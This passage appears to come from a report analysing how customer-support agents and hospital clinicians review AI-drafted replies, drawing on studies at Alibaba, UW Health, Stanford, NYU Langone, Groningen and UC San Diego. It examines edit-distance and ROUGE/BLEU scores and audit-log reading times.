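A more recent study, *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026), counts unchanged and edited suggestions separately. It reports an experiment on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, in January and February 2024. The company randomly gave 2,895 of 5,940 fairly new support agents an assistant that suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution. Agents with the assistant could send a suggestion with one click, copy and edit it, or write their own reply.

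Agents sent a suggestion unchanged in 17.1 percent of their chats and an edited one in another 4.4 percent, so about 80 percent of the chats in which they used the assistant involved unchanged text. This makes S about 0.8 in the earlier model, so agents may have read closely in as few as a fifth of those chats. Unchanged use rose steadily over the four weeks while edited use stayed about level, which could reflect growing trust, less checking or both.

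Ni and colleagues also come close to testing whether agents noticed wrong diagnoses. When a chat ended, the agent had to record the type of problem, such as a refund or a repair. Agents had used a suggestion in 22.8 percent of chats where the suggestion's category matched the recorded one, and in 19.1 percent of chats where it did not. The gap was about as small for the agents with the highest customer ratings as for those with the lowest.

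Ni and colleagues take this as evidence that agents chose selectively. If so, the agents were only slightly selective, but the measure is crude. About 31 percent of suggestions fitted none of the five main categories, often because they were general, like "How may I help you?", and many of these harmless suggestions counted as mismatches. Agents may also have corrected wrong suggestions before sending them, since the 19.1 percent includes edited suggestions. The measure can also miss wrong suggestions, because an agent who accepted a wrong diagnosis might record the same wrong category, and the chat would count as a match.

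Recorded decision times averaged about 6 to 8 seconds. That is long enough to read two lines of text but probably too short to check an order history the agent hadn't already opened. Agents were also handling two or three chats at once.

Agents' survey answers did not quite match their logged behavior. In an anonymous survey five months later, 67 percent of 834 agents said they tended to follow the assistant at peak hours or under a heavy workload, and only 9 percent said they did when work was light. The experiment's logs show slightly less use of the assistant when an agent had more chats open. Both could be accurate, because open chats are only one measure of workload and the agents had several more months of experience by the time of the survey. Still, self-reports alone are a risky basis for judging how people use suggestions under pressure.

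Customers came back with the same problem within three days 38 percent of the time, and the assistant did not change this rate. The rate should have risen if the assistant had led agents to send many more wrong solutions. It did rise by 0.9 percentage points among the highest-rated fifth of agents, and their customer ratings fell. These agents used the assistant in only 18 percent of chats, compared with 39 percent for the lowest-rated fifth. Ni and colleagues think the cause was distraction, because the top agents spent more time away in other chats and answered more slowly. They found little sign that these agents had accepted more bad suggestions.

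By August 2024, Alibaba also had AI that could resolve some standard chats by itself. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) found that human agents who stepped in could preserve service quality when the AI had reached a technical limit, but were less effective once the customer was frustrated.

### What a support manager sees

Most managers have data from a dashboard but not from an experiment. Front makes shared inboxes for support teams, and its *Copilot report* describes a dashboard that the company lists as "coming soon". It counts replies eligible for a suggestion, suggestions made, suggestions sent and suggestions sent with minor edits. It also shows reply times for human teammates and for Copilot, the AI assistant.

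Front does not define a minor edit or explain whether its count of sent suggestions includes those sent with minor edits. Suppose it shows 600 suggestions, 250 sent and 50 sent with minor edits. Agents sent 200 suggestions unchanged (33 percent) if the 250 includes the 50, or 250 (42 percent) if the counts are separate.

The remaining 300 or 350 suggestions are harder to interpret. Agents may have read some carefully and rejected them, never looked at others, and rewritten others so heavily that they no longer counted as minor edits. In *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter? (2025)*, a small study of mental-health volunteers talking to a simulated client, some participants combined several suggestions into one reply. Software that compares a reply with one suggestion at a time could easily miss that.

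The dashboard's graph over time includes suggestions sent but not those sent with minor edits, so a manager could see use grow for months without noticing that agents had stopped correcting the suggestions. A manager who uses the reply times to reward speed will also discourage checking, because an agent who looks up the refund policy before sending a suggestion will be slower than one who doesn't.

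Managers can, however, click on a metric and read a sample of the conversations behind it. If a manager reads 50 of 200 unchanged replies and finds mistakes in two, that suggests about eight of the 200 contain mistakes. To judge how well agents catch mistakes, the manager also needs to know how many they stopped. If 32 of the suggestions that agents changed or didn't use contained mistakes, and none of those mistakes reached a customer, agents stopped 32 out of about 40, or about 80 percent. The manager can calculate this only if the software keeps the original text of those suggestions. Even then, agents may have ignored some of the 32 without reading them.

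## Draft replies to patients in American hospitals

Researchers at UW Health in Wisconsin had both the original draft of each reply and the message sent to the patient, so they could check what the support manager's dashboard doesn't show. In 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 drafted 7,605 replies for the health system's physicians, who sent 18 of them without changing a character. At Alibaba, agents sent unchanged text in about 80 percent of the chats in which they used a suggestion.

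### How a draft reaches the clinician

American hospitals have mostly tried AI drafts inside Epic, an electronic record system with a portal called MyChart, where patients write to their clinics. Garcia, Ma and colleagues (2024) describe the process at Stanford in *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*. When a message arrives, a model smaller than GPT-4 sorts it into one of four categories: general questions, test results, medications or paperwork. Each category has its own prompt, the written instructions for GPT-4. The software adds the patient's message, details from the record such as age and allergies, and the note from the last clinic visit. GPT-4 then writes the draft.

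The clinician sees the draft beside the patient's message and clicks either "Start with Draft" or "Start Blank Reply". NYU Langone's clinicians could also use their usual reply window instead. Unlike an Uber driver's tap, neither button sends a reply. "Start with Draft" opens the draft as editable text, and the clinician has to press send separately.

The model drafts replies with much less information than the clinician has. *Utility of Artificial Intelligence–Generative Draft Replies to Patient Messages* (English, Laughlin and colleagues, 2024) gives examples from UCHealth in Colorado. When a patient reported a sudden discharge from one nostril, the draft raised the possibility of leaking brain fluid. That might have suited a neurosurgery clinic, but the model had no information about which kind of clinic it was writing for. When another patient wanted to send a gift basket, the draft politely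 declined because of "professional boundaries". Nothing in that wording would have alerted a doctor who was skimming, but the American Medical Association's ethics code allows gifts in limited circumstances, so a doctor who sent the draft without thinking would have refused the gift for an oversimplified reason.

### The 18 unchanged messages at UW Health

The 27 physicians at UW Health started their replies from 1,327 of the 7,605 drafts, or about 17 percent. Afshar and colleagues scored how similar each draft was to the final message, using the scaled edit distance described earlier. The table uses their cutoffs and shows the results as shares of the 1,327 drafts used and of all 7,605.

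| Result | Similarity score | Drafts | Share of 7,605 generated | Share of 1,327 used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identical | above 0.9999 | 18 | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| Nearly identical | 0.9750 to 0.9999 | 184 | 2.4% | 13.9% |
| Similar | 0.6666 to 0.9750 | 502 | 6.6% | 37.8% |
| Used, but different | below 0.6666 | 623 | 8.2% | 46.9% |
| Not used | none | 6,278 | 82.6% | none |

The identical and nearly identical drafts make up 2.7 percent of drafts generated and 15.2 percent of drafts used. The study combines the last two rows into one group of 6,901. Subtracting the 6,278 unused drafts leaves 623 that physicians started from and then rewrote heavily. This figure assumes that physicians used every draft in the first three rows, which is reasonably safe because a doctor writing from scratch would hardly ever reproduce two-thirds of a draft by chance.

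In the earlier model, a sent-as-is rate of 1.4 percent means that physicians closely read at least 98.6 percent of the drafts they used, but a routine signature can invalidate that inference. Adding "Best wishes, Dr Lee" to a 600-character draft inserts 19 characters. If the scores are calculated as 1 − d/n, that alone changes the rating of an otherwise untouched draft from "identical" to "similar", skipping "nearly identical". A physician who signed every message this way would never be counted as sending a draft unchanged, however little of it they had read.

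The 623 heavily rewritten drafts are better evidence of review. It is hard to change more than a third of a message without reading much of it, although a doctor could cut the last two paragraphs because the draft was too long. If only those drafts are counted, physicians paid real attention to at least about 47 percent of the drafts they used. The true share is probably well above that, but the edit scores can't show how much higher it is, or whether the physicians also caught clinical errors.

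Fourteen of the 18 identical messages came after late August 2023, when UW Health introduced a new prompt. Identical messages rose from 0.5 to 2.6 percent of drafts used, but with so few messages, the rise could be due to chance.

UW Health tells patients in general terms that AI may help draft replies, but does not label individual messages. At UCHealth, every outgoing draft includes the words "Automatically generated and then edited by", followed by the name of a clinician or staff member. If someone sends a draft unchanged and leaves that line in, the patient reads that a person edited it when nobody did. This may be rare among physicians and other senior clinicians there. English and colleagues surveyed 43 of them, and only 5 agreed that drafts seldom needed significant edits.

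### Higher use after nurses joined

In December 2023, UW Health added 17 nurses to the 27 physicians. Over the next two months, the group used 920 of 2,573 drafts, or 35.8 percent. Staff also received more training then, so the nurses may not account for the whole rise. If the physicians had stayed at their most recent rate of about 15 percent and received half of the drafts, the nurses would have had to use about 57 percent of theirs.

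UCHealth's nurses liked the drafts too. Eleven of 12 said they could reply more quickly, compared with 20 of the 43 physicians and other senior clinicians. Eight of the 12 nurses saw minimal risk of giving incorrect information, but only 12 of the 43 senior clinicians did. English and colleagues suggest that physicians may get the more complex messages, which are harder for the model. If so, the nurses could be right to trust their drafts more.

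People who see little risk of error have less reason to look for one, so it would be useful to know how often nurses send drafts unchanged. But Afshar and colleagues' edit scores cover only the months before the nurses joined. The 1.4 percent figure applies to 27 physicians, most of whom chose not to use most of the drafts they were offered.

### Two averages at Stanford

Stanford's pilot covered 162 clinicians in primary care and gastroenterology for five weeks in the summer of 2023. Garcia and colleagues report a mean use rate of 20 percent. They calculated each clinician's rate from only the replies for which a draft was available, then averaged the rates, so a physician who sent two such replies counts as much as a nurse who sent 200.

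Suppose the physician uses one draft in 2 replies (50 percent) and the nurse uses 20 in 200 (10 percent). The average of their rates is 30 percent, but together they used 21 drafts in 202 replies, or about 10 percent. On average, each Stanford clinician used 8.6 drafts in 59.4 replies with a draft available, so the rate across all replies is 8.6 ÷ 59.4, or 14.5 percent.

| Group at Stanford | Average of individual rates | All replies pooled |
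| --- | --- | --- |
| Primary care physicians and advanced practice clinicians | 15% | 13% |
| Primary care nurses | 11% | 5% |
| Primary care pharmacists | 44% | 29% |
| Gastroenterology physicians and advanced practice clinicians | 24% | 9% |
| Gastroenterology nurses | 29% | 24% |
| Everyone | 20% | 14.5% |

In gastroenterology, physicians and advanced practice clinicians (mainly nurse practitioners and physician assistants) each sent only about 13 replies for which a draft was available, and each used about one draft. With so few replies, using a single draft can raise an individual's rate from zero to 10 or 20 percent, so the average of these rates is weak evidence of how the group treats its messages.

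The ten gastroenterology nurses used about 450 drafts, nearly a third of those used in the pilot. The four primary care nurses seldom used theirs and on balance would not have recommended the software. The difference between nurses and doctors therefore doesn't fully explain who accepts drafts. The kind of message probably matters more than the job title, although four nurses are too few to be sure.

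In their written comments, clinicians complained more about tone and length than about accuracy. Of the 26 comments about tone, 14 were negative, as were 8 of the 11 about length and 5 of the 9 about accuracy. One clinician would have answered a refill request with a short "Yes, I will send!", but the draft was almost a whole letter. A clinician could reject that draft for its length alone, so a rejection would not show that anyone had checked its facts.

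### Prompt changes and reply times at NYU Langone

At NYU Langone, 75 staff used 19.4 percent of the drafts they were shown over ten months from October 2023. The comparable Stanford figure is the pooled 14.5 percent, not the better-known 20 percent. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* reports that use at NYU Langone rose from 12 to 20 percent during that time, particularly among physicians, as the hospital refined its prompts.

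Staff preferred drafts that were short, readable and informative. Physicians leaned towards neutral wording, while support staff were more receptive to warmth. These preferences suggest that people looked at the drafts before choosing. But simple questions also tend to produce short drafts, so some of the apparent preference for short drafts may just reflect people's willingness to let software answer simple questions.

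According to NYU Tandon, the median response took 331 seconds with a draft and 355 seconds from scratch, a saving of 24 seconds, or about 7 percent. More than five minutes is long enough to check a draft properly, but that time also includes everything else that goes into a reply. The saving itself may be partly due to staff choosing drafts that answered easy messages, which they would have finished sooner anyway.

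The two times also limit how much attention rejected drafts can have received if the software was to save any time overall. Treating the medians as averages, and weighting them by how often staff used a draft, gives

0.194 × 331 + 0.806 × 355 ≈ 350 seconds

per reply. The 355 seconds already include any time that staff spent looking at a draft before rejecting it. Call that time t. Without the software, and with messages of equal difficulty, a reply would take 355 − t seconds. The software saves time only if 350 is less than 355 − t, so t has to be under about five seconds. An ordinary reader gets through perhaps 20 words in that time. If staff considered each draft properly before rejecting it, the hospital probably lost time on the whole, even though each used draft looked like a saving.

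### Whether people read the drafts they reject

A low use rate can look like evidence of a critical workforce. But just as an unchanged draft may be one that nobody read, so may a rejected one. Let r be the share of drafts that people consider at all, and a the share of those that they find good enough to start from. If nobody starts from a draft without considering it first, the use rate is

U = r × a

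UW Health's 17 percent could come from physicians who considered every draft and used one in six, or from physicians who looked at a quarter of the drafts and used about 70 percent of those.

The number of drafts that UW Health's physicians actually rejected is uncertain, because the 6,278 unused drafts may include some for messages that needed no answer. If the physicians had left 80 percent of messages unanswered, as NYU Langone's staff did, they would have written only 1,521 replies and started 87 percent of them from a draft. The rates at Stanford and NYU Langone make a figure that high unlikely, but a rejection rate is hard to interpret unless the hospital also counts replies.

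Some clinicians clearly did read drafts they disliked. Physicians at UW Health gave drafts a thumbs-down 775 times. Even if none of those drafts were used, they would account for only 12 percent of the unused drafts. A Stanford clinician complained of having to read each draft before starting on the request, without knowing whether it was "even appropriate".

Stanford's logs could in principle show how common this was. Garcia and colleagues measured the time from a clinician's last opening of a message to the click that began a reply. If clinicians had spent 20 seconds on every available draft, this time should have risen by about 15 seconds, since three-quarters of replies had a draft. It rose by 6.7 seconds on average, but the change varied so much between clinicians that the true average could plausibly be anything from a fall of 8 seconds to a rise of 21. The result is therefore consistent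 with clinicians reading every draft or none. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* reports that reading time did increase at UC San Diego.

The main evidence for habit is that physicians at UW Health used drafts less after a prompt change improved them. The use rate fell from 20.0 to 14.7 percent, even though thumbs-down ratings also fell, from 12.0 to 8.2 percent of drafts. Afshar and colleagues suggest that physicians formed an opinion of the drafts early on and did not revise it. That would explain both the fall in use and the higher use once new people joined. Inattention may also explain part of the drop in thumbs-down ratings, since physicians who stop reading drafts also stop rating them.

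*Poetic or Prosaic?*, a study of 30 primary care physicians at another academic health system, also found that use declined over time despite changes to the prompts. Physicians were shown 21,073 of the 66,200 drafts generated and used 2,264, or 11 percent of those shown. They used only 3.4 percent of all drafts generated, because that total includes drafts from a baseline period in which physicians did not see them.

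By contrast, NYU Langone's rate rose from 12 to 20 percent. *An AI-Powered Strategy for Managing Patient Messaging Load and Reducing Burnout* (2025) reports a higher average use rate, 38 percent, in a pilot with 323 participants in 13 specialties. Clinicians used 43 percent of drafts and saved a negligible 3 seconds per message, while support staff saved 23 seconds. Clinicians may have typed less but used the time to check the drafts, though they may also have had less typing to save.

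Hospitals could test whether staff judge each draft or act out of habit by randomly assigning the old or new prompt to each message, without telling staff which was used. Staff who consider the drafts should use more of the better ones from the first day, while those who ignore drafts would use both kinds at the same low rate. A before-and-after comparison like UW Health's or NYU Langone's can't separate judgement from habit, because people's habits and the prompts changed over the same months.

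Even careful rejection of some drafts would be weak evidence of how closely people review the ones they keep. A physician may dismiss four drafts out of five for being wordy, then send the fifth after a quick look because it is short.

### Dartmouth's estimate of editing work

*AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, Dartmouth's account of the 2026 study by Seegmiller and colleagues, describes an "online patient portal that uses AI" and reports that adapting the models could cut editing by 26 percent. However, the hospital had not put the models into use, so no clinician edited their drafts for real patients. The study compared the drafts with replies that clinicians had written independently. Clinicians had sent some of these replies to patients in the past, and the team paid clinicians to write the others carefully. The 26 percent figure comes from 100 partly synthetic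 messages with the paid clinicians' replies.

It is also a reduction compared with an unusual starting point. Let D be the number of sentences in the draft, R the number in the clinician's own reply and M the number that match. Deleting the whole draft and writing the reply in its place takes D + R changes. Keeping the matching sentences takes (D − M) + (R − M). The share of changes saved is therefore

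2M / (D + R)

The study's combined score, F1, runs from 0 to 1 and equals the share of changes a clinician saves by editing the draft instead of deleting it all and starting over. Suppose the draft has ten sentences, the clinician's reply has five, and two match. Starting over would take 15 changes, while editing takes 11 (eight deletions and three new sentences), a saving of 27 percent. But a clinician who clicked "Start Blank Reply" would have nothing to delete and only five sentences to write. Compared with a blank reply, the draft saves time only if reading its ten sentences and deleting eight is quicker than writing two more.

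Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, thinks from experience that a doctor who has to change 75 percent of a draft may be better off writing from scratch. He guesses that the share has to fall below 30 percent before there is a substantial benefit.

A draft can be good even if it poorly matches the reply a clinician wrote. When the team treated one clinician's reply as the draft for another, it scored 0.24, about the same as the best AI models (0.25 and 0.26). Two competent people often answer the same patient differently, and either might have sent the other's reply with few changes if shown it as a draft. Even among the drafts they chose to use, UW Health's physicians left only 15 percent almost unchanged.

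Dartmouth's comparison better shows what a reviewer should look for. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36 percent of their replies, while models without special adaptation did so in 2 percent. The models offered a medical assessment in 89 percent of drafts, compared with 34 percent of the clinicians' replies. In one case, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote that she was constantly nauseous. The AI draft suggested that the medication might require a change in diet, but the physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

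### Hospital studies published in 2026

No American hospital seems to have published a newer sent-as-is rate for patient messages than UW Health's from 2023. The largest recent study, from Columbia University Irving Medical Center, measures speed instead. It covers 983,154 first replies by 1,542 clinicians, from before and after Columbia switched on Epic's drafts in December 2024. *AI Portal Replies Do Not Always Save Time* (Yesil, 2026) reports that turnaround time was 8.6 percent longer after the rollout, but 29.5 percent shorter when clinicians used a draft. *AI-drafted responses to patient messages linked to faster reply times* (Overton, 2026) also notes the longer turnaround.

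Columbia's clinicians chose when to use a draft, so the faster replies may have been to easier messages. For messages that arrived outside clinic hours, using a draft also raised the share of replies that clinicians sent after hours by 4.5 percentage points. Yesil attributes this to drafts making it easier to answer from home. Clinicians answering in the evening may check drafts less carefully, but the study did not measure accuracy.

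Xi (2026), in *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients*, summarises work by Poursoltan and colleagues on how long physicians' edits took. Clinical interpretation took the most time per message, while scheduling edits took the most time in total because there were so many of them. In a clinic with this pattern, a high edit rate could consist mostly of corrected appointment details, with far fewer changes to the medical advice.

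The quality of the drafts may also have limited their use in the early pilots. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026) asked six clinicians to rate replies to 51 messages without knowing which system had written them. Epic's drafts averaged 2.95 out of 5 for quality, compared with 4.27 and 4.39 for two systems that the hospital ran itself with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The clinicians also expected to spend less effort editing the newer systems' drafts. If hospitals adopt drafts like these, physicians will probably send far more than 1.4 percent of them unchanged, even if they read every one as closely as before.

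## Reading and writing times in Groningen and San Diego

A doctor who opens a 50-word draft and sends it two seconds later can't have read it. An edit count doesn't show this, but an audit log records when the doctor opened and sent the draft. Researchers at university hospitals in Groningen, the Netherlands, and San Diego used such logs to measure how long clinicians spent on a message before starting a reply and how long they then took to write it.

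### How much of the draft Groningen's clinicians kept

*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, by Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues (2025), covers 919 replies that 100 clinicians in 14 specialties sent between March and June 2024. The clinicians used Epic's drafting software, which wrote in Dutch. Like the American clinicians, they could start with the draft or a blank reply. For safety, the hospital did not let them send a draft directly from the screen where they made that choice.

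Clinicians in Groningen started from the draft in 529 replies, or 58 percent of all replies. UW Health's 17 percent is much lower, but it is a share of all drafts generated. In 302 of the 529 Groningen replies that started from a draft, the sent message matched the draft by less than 10 percent on the study's measure. The other 227 matched by at least 10 percent. They make up 43 percent of the replies started from a draft and about a quarter of all replies.

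Clinicians had to rewrite some drafts because the hospital, to comply with European rules on medical devices, had instructed the model not to give medical advice. Drafts could therefore easily lack what the patient wanted to know. In one published example, a draft confirmed that norovirus can remain in the stool for up to three weeks and recommended waiting that long before sending a sample. The clinician recommended four weeks and explained what might follow if the test value was high. The clinician may have spotted a problem in the draft, or may have skimmed it and written what they would have written anyway.

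### ROUGE-1 and BLEU-1

Instead of edit distance, the Groningen team used two scores that count matching words. Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, proposed the first as a way to judge summaries, and Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *BLEU*, proposed the second for machine translation. Both compare a text with a reference. If the draft is the reference, D is its number of words, S is the number of words in the sent message and m is the number of words that match, then

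ROUGE-1 = m / D

BLEU-1 = (m / S) × b

ROUGE-1 is the share of the draft that survives in the sent message. BLEU-1 is the share of the sent message that matches the draft, multiplied by a factor b. This factor is e^(1 − D/S) when the sent message is shorter than the draft and 1 otherwise, where D and S are the lengths of the draft and the sent message. Without b, a two-word reply could get a perfect BLEU-1 score.

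Suppose the draft is "Please take the tablets with food".

| Sent message | Matching words | ROUGE-1 | BLEU-1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Please take the tablets with food and call us if you feel sick | 6 of 13 | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| Take with food | 3 of 3 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Please take the tablets without food | 5 of 6 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The scores differ most when a clinician keeps the whole draft and adds a lot to it. The message that tells the patient to do the opposite of the draft's advice is close to the draft on both scores.

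Groningen's two scores disagree far more than they should. The last column of this table shows the BLEU-1 score that the other medians imply.

| Replies | Draft length (words) | Sent length (words) | ROUGE-1 | BLEU-1, reported | BLEU-1, implied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Started from draft, at least 10% match | 53 | 54 | 0.86 | 0.51 | 0.84 |
| Started from draft, under 10% match | 50 | 37 | 0.58 | 0.01 | 0.55 |
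| Started blank | 49 | 34 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.15 |

The middle row is very hard to explain, even though medians don't have to be exactly consistent with each other. Half of those 302 messages had a ROUGE-1 score of 0.58 or more. A message that keeps 58 percent of a draft's words can have a BLEU-1 score below 0.1 only if it is almost six times as long as the draft, and these messages were typically shorter. If the team used the sent message as the reference instead, the draft would have to be almost six times as long as the message.

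The cause may be the software the team used to calculate its scores, a free programming library called the Natural Language Toolkit. Lee, Li and colleagues write in *BLEU Score*, the library's documentation, that the standard setting also counts matching runs of two, three and four words, and that the score drops to about zero if no run of four matches. If a clinician changed only every fourth word of a draft, the message would then score almost zero. The study does not report which setting the team used, so this is only a possible explanation.

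Even a correctly calculated BLEU score is a poor way to sort individual messages. Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU to match human judgement on average over a whole collection of texts, and warned that scores for single sentences would often differ from human judgement.

Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues write that the clinicians in the middle row removed more than 90 percent of the draft, but the ROUGE-1 scores suggest that they typically kept more than half of its words. Probably well over a quarter of all replies therefore contained a substantial amount of draft text. The share can't be much more than 58 percent, because clinicians started only 58 percent of replies from a draft.

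The study's figure for "words adjusted" does not help settle this. It is the difference in length between the draft and the sent message, as a percentage of the draft's length. By this measure, a clinician who replaces a 50-word draft with 50 different words has adjusted 0 percent. Clinicians who started from a blank reply adjusted 46 percent of the draft, less than the 51 percent for the 302 replies that began as drafts.

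### Nineteen seconds before starting

The times don't depend on either score, except that the study used the 10 percent threshold to group the replies.

| Median seconds | Before starting the reply | Writing | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Started blank | 34 | 88 | 157 |
| Started from draft, at least 10% match | 53 | 74 | 153 |
| Started from draft, under 10% match | 54 | 100 | 171 |

(The rows don't add up because each column has its own median.)

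Clinicians who kept draft text took 19 seconds longer to start than those who chose a blank reply, then spent 14 seconds less on writing. The 4-second difference in total time was not statistically significant. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, likewise found that measured time savings were inconsistent.

Nineteen seconds is about the time it takes to read a draft once. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words per minute on average, with most between 175 and 300. The average reader would need about 13 seconds for a 53-word draft, and most adults would need 11 to 18 seconds. Reading speeds in Dutch may differ a little.

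If clinicians were reading the whole draft before they clicked, longer drafts should have delayed them more. The study splits the 227 replies that kept draft text by length:

| Message length | Median draft length (words) | Seconds before starting | Seconds writing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short | 34 | 56 | 43 |
| Middle | 53 | 53 | 74 |
| Long | 100 | 55 | 145 |

Reading a 100-word draft should take about 17 seconds longer than reading a 34-word one, but clinicians started their replies after about the same time. Writing time rose steeply with length, so they may have glanced at the draft, decided it was usable and read the rest while editing. The groups are small and the times within each vary widely, so a modest effect of length could have gone unnoticed. Still, the 19 seconds look more like time spent choosing a draft than reading it in full.

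For replies that fell below the threshold, the times do help distinguish accidental clicks on the draft from deliberate ones, which an edit count alone could not do. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues suggest that some of these clinicians had meant to start with a blank reply and clicked on the draft by accident. If that had been common, they should have started about as quickly as the people who chose a blank reply. They took 54 seconds instead of 34, so most of them probably clicked on purpose and then found that the draft needed more work.

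The 19-second gap may also come partly from differences between departments. Clinicians in gastroenterology, rheumatology and oncology wrote three-quarters of the blank replies but only about a third of the replies started from a draft. Ear, nose and throat specialists and neurologists started from the draft more than 90 percent of the time. If oncologists already know what they want to write when they open a message, or get different questions, they would start replying sooner for reasons unrelated to the draft. Comparing each clinician's draft-based replies with their own blank ones would reduce this problem, but clinicians would still choose blank replies for certain kinds of message.

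Timing data are most useful for ruling out review. A draft of n words takes about 60n/238 seconds to read at average speed, so anyone who sends it much sooner cannot have read all of it. In Groningen, three-quarters of the replies that kept draft text took at least 37 seconds to write, which is long enough to read 147 words, almost three times the length of the typical draft. Most of these clinicians therefore had time to read what they sent, but the figures don't show whether they did. Finding the exceptions would require matching each reply's time to the length of its draft, which the published averages don't allow.

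### Reading times in San Diego

*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, by Tai-Seale and colleagues (2024), has a better comparison group. In the summer of 2023, 52 primary care physicians at UC San Diego Health volunteered to try Epic's drafts. The researchers randomly assigned 25 to get drafts immediately and 27 to get them three weeks later. Another 70 physicians in the same departments did not volunteer and got no drafts during the study.

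The team compared 10,679 replies from before and after AI drafts became available. With drafts, physicians spent 21.8 percent longer on a message before starting to reply, though the true increase could plausibly be from 5 to 41 percent. Writing time fell by 5.9 percent, which was not statistically significant, and replies grew 17.9 percent longer.

Longer replies in about the same writing time suggest that physicians were sending text they hadn't typed. But the study did not record whether they clicked "Start with Draft", so its averages mix replies based on drafts with replies written from scratch.

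The table gives the median time before starting a reply, with the lower quartile in brackets. A quarter of replies were started within the lower-quartile time.

| Seconds before starting the reply | Three weeks before | Weeks 1–3 | Weeks 4–6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drafts from week 1 | 26 (11) | 31 (15) | 31 (14) |
| Drafts from week 4 | 25 (10) | 29 (11) | 32 (15) |
| No drafts | 21 (9) | 22 (9) | 23 (9) |

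In the first three weeks, the median rose by 4 seconds for the physicians still waiting for drafts and by 5 seconds for those who already had them. Something other than the drafts, such as harder messages or knowing they were in a study, may have slowed both groups of volunteers. The estimate of 21.8 percent also relies on the 70 physicians who never volunteered, and they may differ from the volunteers in relevant ways.

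The lower quartiles match the arrival of the drafts more closely. They rose by about 4 seconds in each group when it got drafts and stayed at 9 seconds for the physicians without them. The upper quartile in the first group hardly changed, from 69 seconds before the drafts arrived to 70 seconds afterwards. The drafts seem to have mainly slowed the replies that physicians would otherwise have started almost at once.

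Four seconds is long enough to read about 16 words. Two drafts that the study prints in full have 103 and 160 words, which would take an average reader 26 and 40 seconds. That seems to mean that physicians barely looked at the drafts, but the average could also hide a few thorough readings. Let r be the share of replies for which a physician looked at the draft before starting, and t the number of seconds each look took. The average increase is

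Δ = r × t

A 21.8 percent increase on 26 seconds is about 6 seconds. If physicians looked at every draft, they spent about 6 seconds on each. If they looked at a quarter of the drafts, they spent about 24 seconds on each, nearly enough to read all of the 103-word draft. Any reading after clicking would count as writing time and not appear in Δ.

Tai-Seale and colleagues suggest that reading took longer either because physicians now had two texts to read instead of one or because they were scrutinising the drafts for invented facts. A physician has to read a draft to check its facts, but can also read it just to see whether its tone is acceptable.

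The printed examples show that some physicians checked the content. The 160-word draft said the physician would review the patient's records to see if further lab tests were needed. The physician replied that they had already reviewed the records and thought no further tests were needed. The draft also offered to prescribe a 1.75 mg dose that the pharmacy had available, but the physician instead raised the risk of side effects and asked what the patient thought. Both changes required knowledge that wasn't in the draft. In the same reply, the physician kept the draft's pleasantries about the Fourth of July and a trip to Thailand word for word.

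Three examples are too few to show how common such checking was. One physician who strongly recommended the software still worried about "inaccuracies that I may miss due to busy workload". Another used the drafts most when covering for colleagues, because replies to unfamiliar patients didn't need to be as personal. Physicians are also least likely to notice a wrong detail from memory when they don't know the patient.

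### What the clock measures

In Groningen and San Diego, as at Stanford, reading time counts from the moment the clinician last opened the message. Suppose a physician reads a draft, spends three minutes in the patient's lab results, opens the message again and clicks "Start with Draft" five seconds later. The log would record a reading time of five seconds, even though the physician had checked the reply properly. If the physician instead leaves the message open during a three-minute phone call, the recorded reading time is more than three minutes.

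Interruptions can raise the mean reading time far above the median. If a clinician starts nine replies after 25 seconds each and a meeting delays the tenth until 2,900 seconds, the median is 25 seconds and the mean is about 313. Garcia and colleagues used means at Stanford and excluded only times above 3,000 seconds. Their mean reading time before the drafts were introduced was 113 seconds, compared with medians of 21 to 26 seconds in San Diego, and much of that gap may come from the difference in method.

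The Groningen team excluded replies that clinicians took more than ten minutes to start or more than six minutes to write, about 4 percent in each case. They assumed that such long times reflected interruptions or multitasking. That is probably true for most of them, but the six-minute limit would also exclude a reply if a clinician spent seven minutes correcting a complicated draft.

*Characterizing electronic health record usage patterns of inpatient medicine residents* found that estimates of doctors' total time in the record system hardly depended on whether the researchers treated a gap as idle after five minutes or after ten. That is reassuring for daily totals, but a one-minute conversation with a colleague is enough to swamp the 19-second difference of interest here, and neither cutoff would remove that minute. *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records*,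 a review, adds that logs miss work outside the record system and that researchers need interviews or observation to understand why people did what they did. If a nurse asks a doctor down the hall about a draft, for example, the log doesn't show that part of the review.

The click that starts a reply also does not reliably separate reading from writing. After Stanford introduced the drafts, its primary care pharmacists took about 50 seconds longer on average to start a reply, while its gastroenterology nurses started about 50 seconds sooner and then spent 40 seconds longer writing. The nurses may have clicked on the draft first and read it in the editing window. With only eight pharmacists and ten nurses, chance could also account for much of the difference. But if people do work in different orders, a longer recorded reading time in one group and a shorter one in another could reflect equally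 careful review.

Even when people do spend time on the text, they may do the wrong kind of checking. In *One page of text*, Strukelj and Niehorster (2018) tracked the eye movements of 60 Swedish speakers as they read 146-word texts and then answered five questions about each. The instructions were to read normally, read thoroughly, skim or look for spelling mistakes, although the texts contained none.

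| Compared with normal reading | Time on the text | Correct answers out of five |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thorough reading | about 32% longer | 0.35 more |
| Spell checking | about 29% longer | 0.72 fewer |
| Skimming | about 43% shorter | 0.69 fewer |

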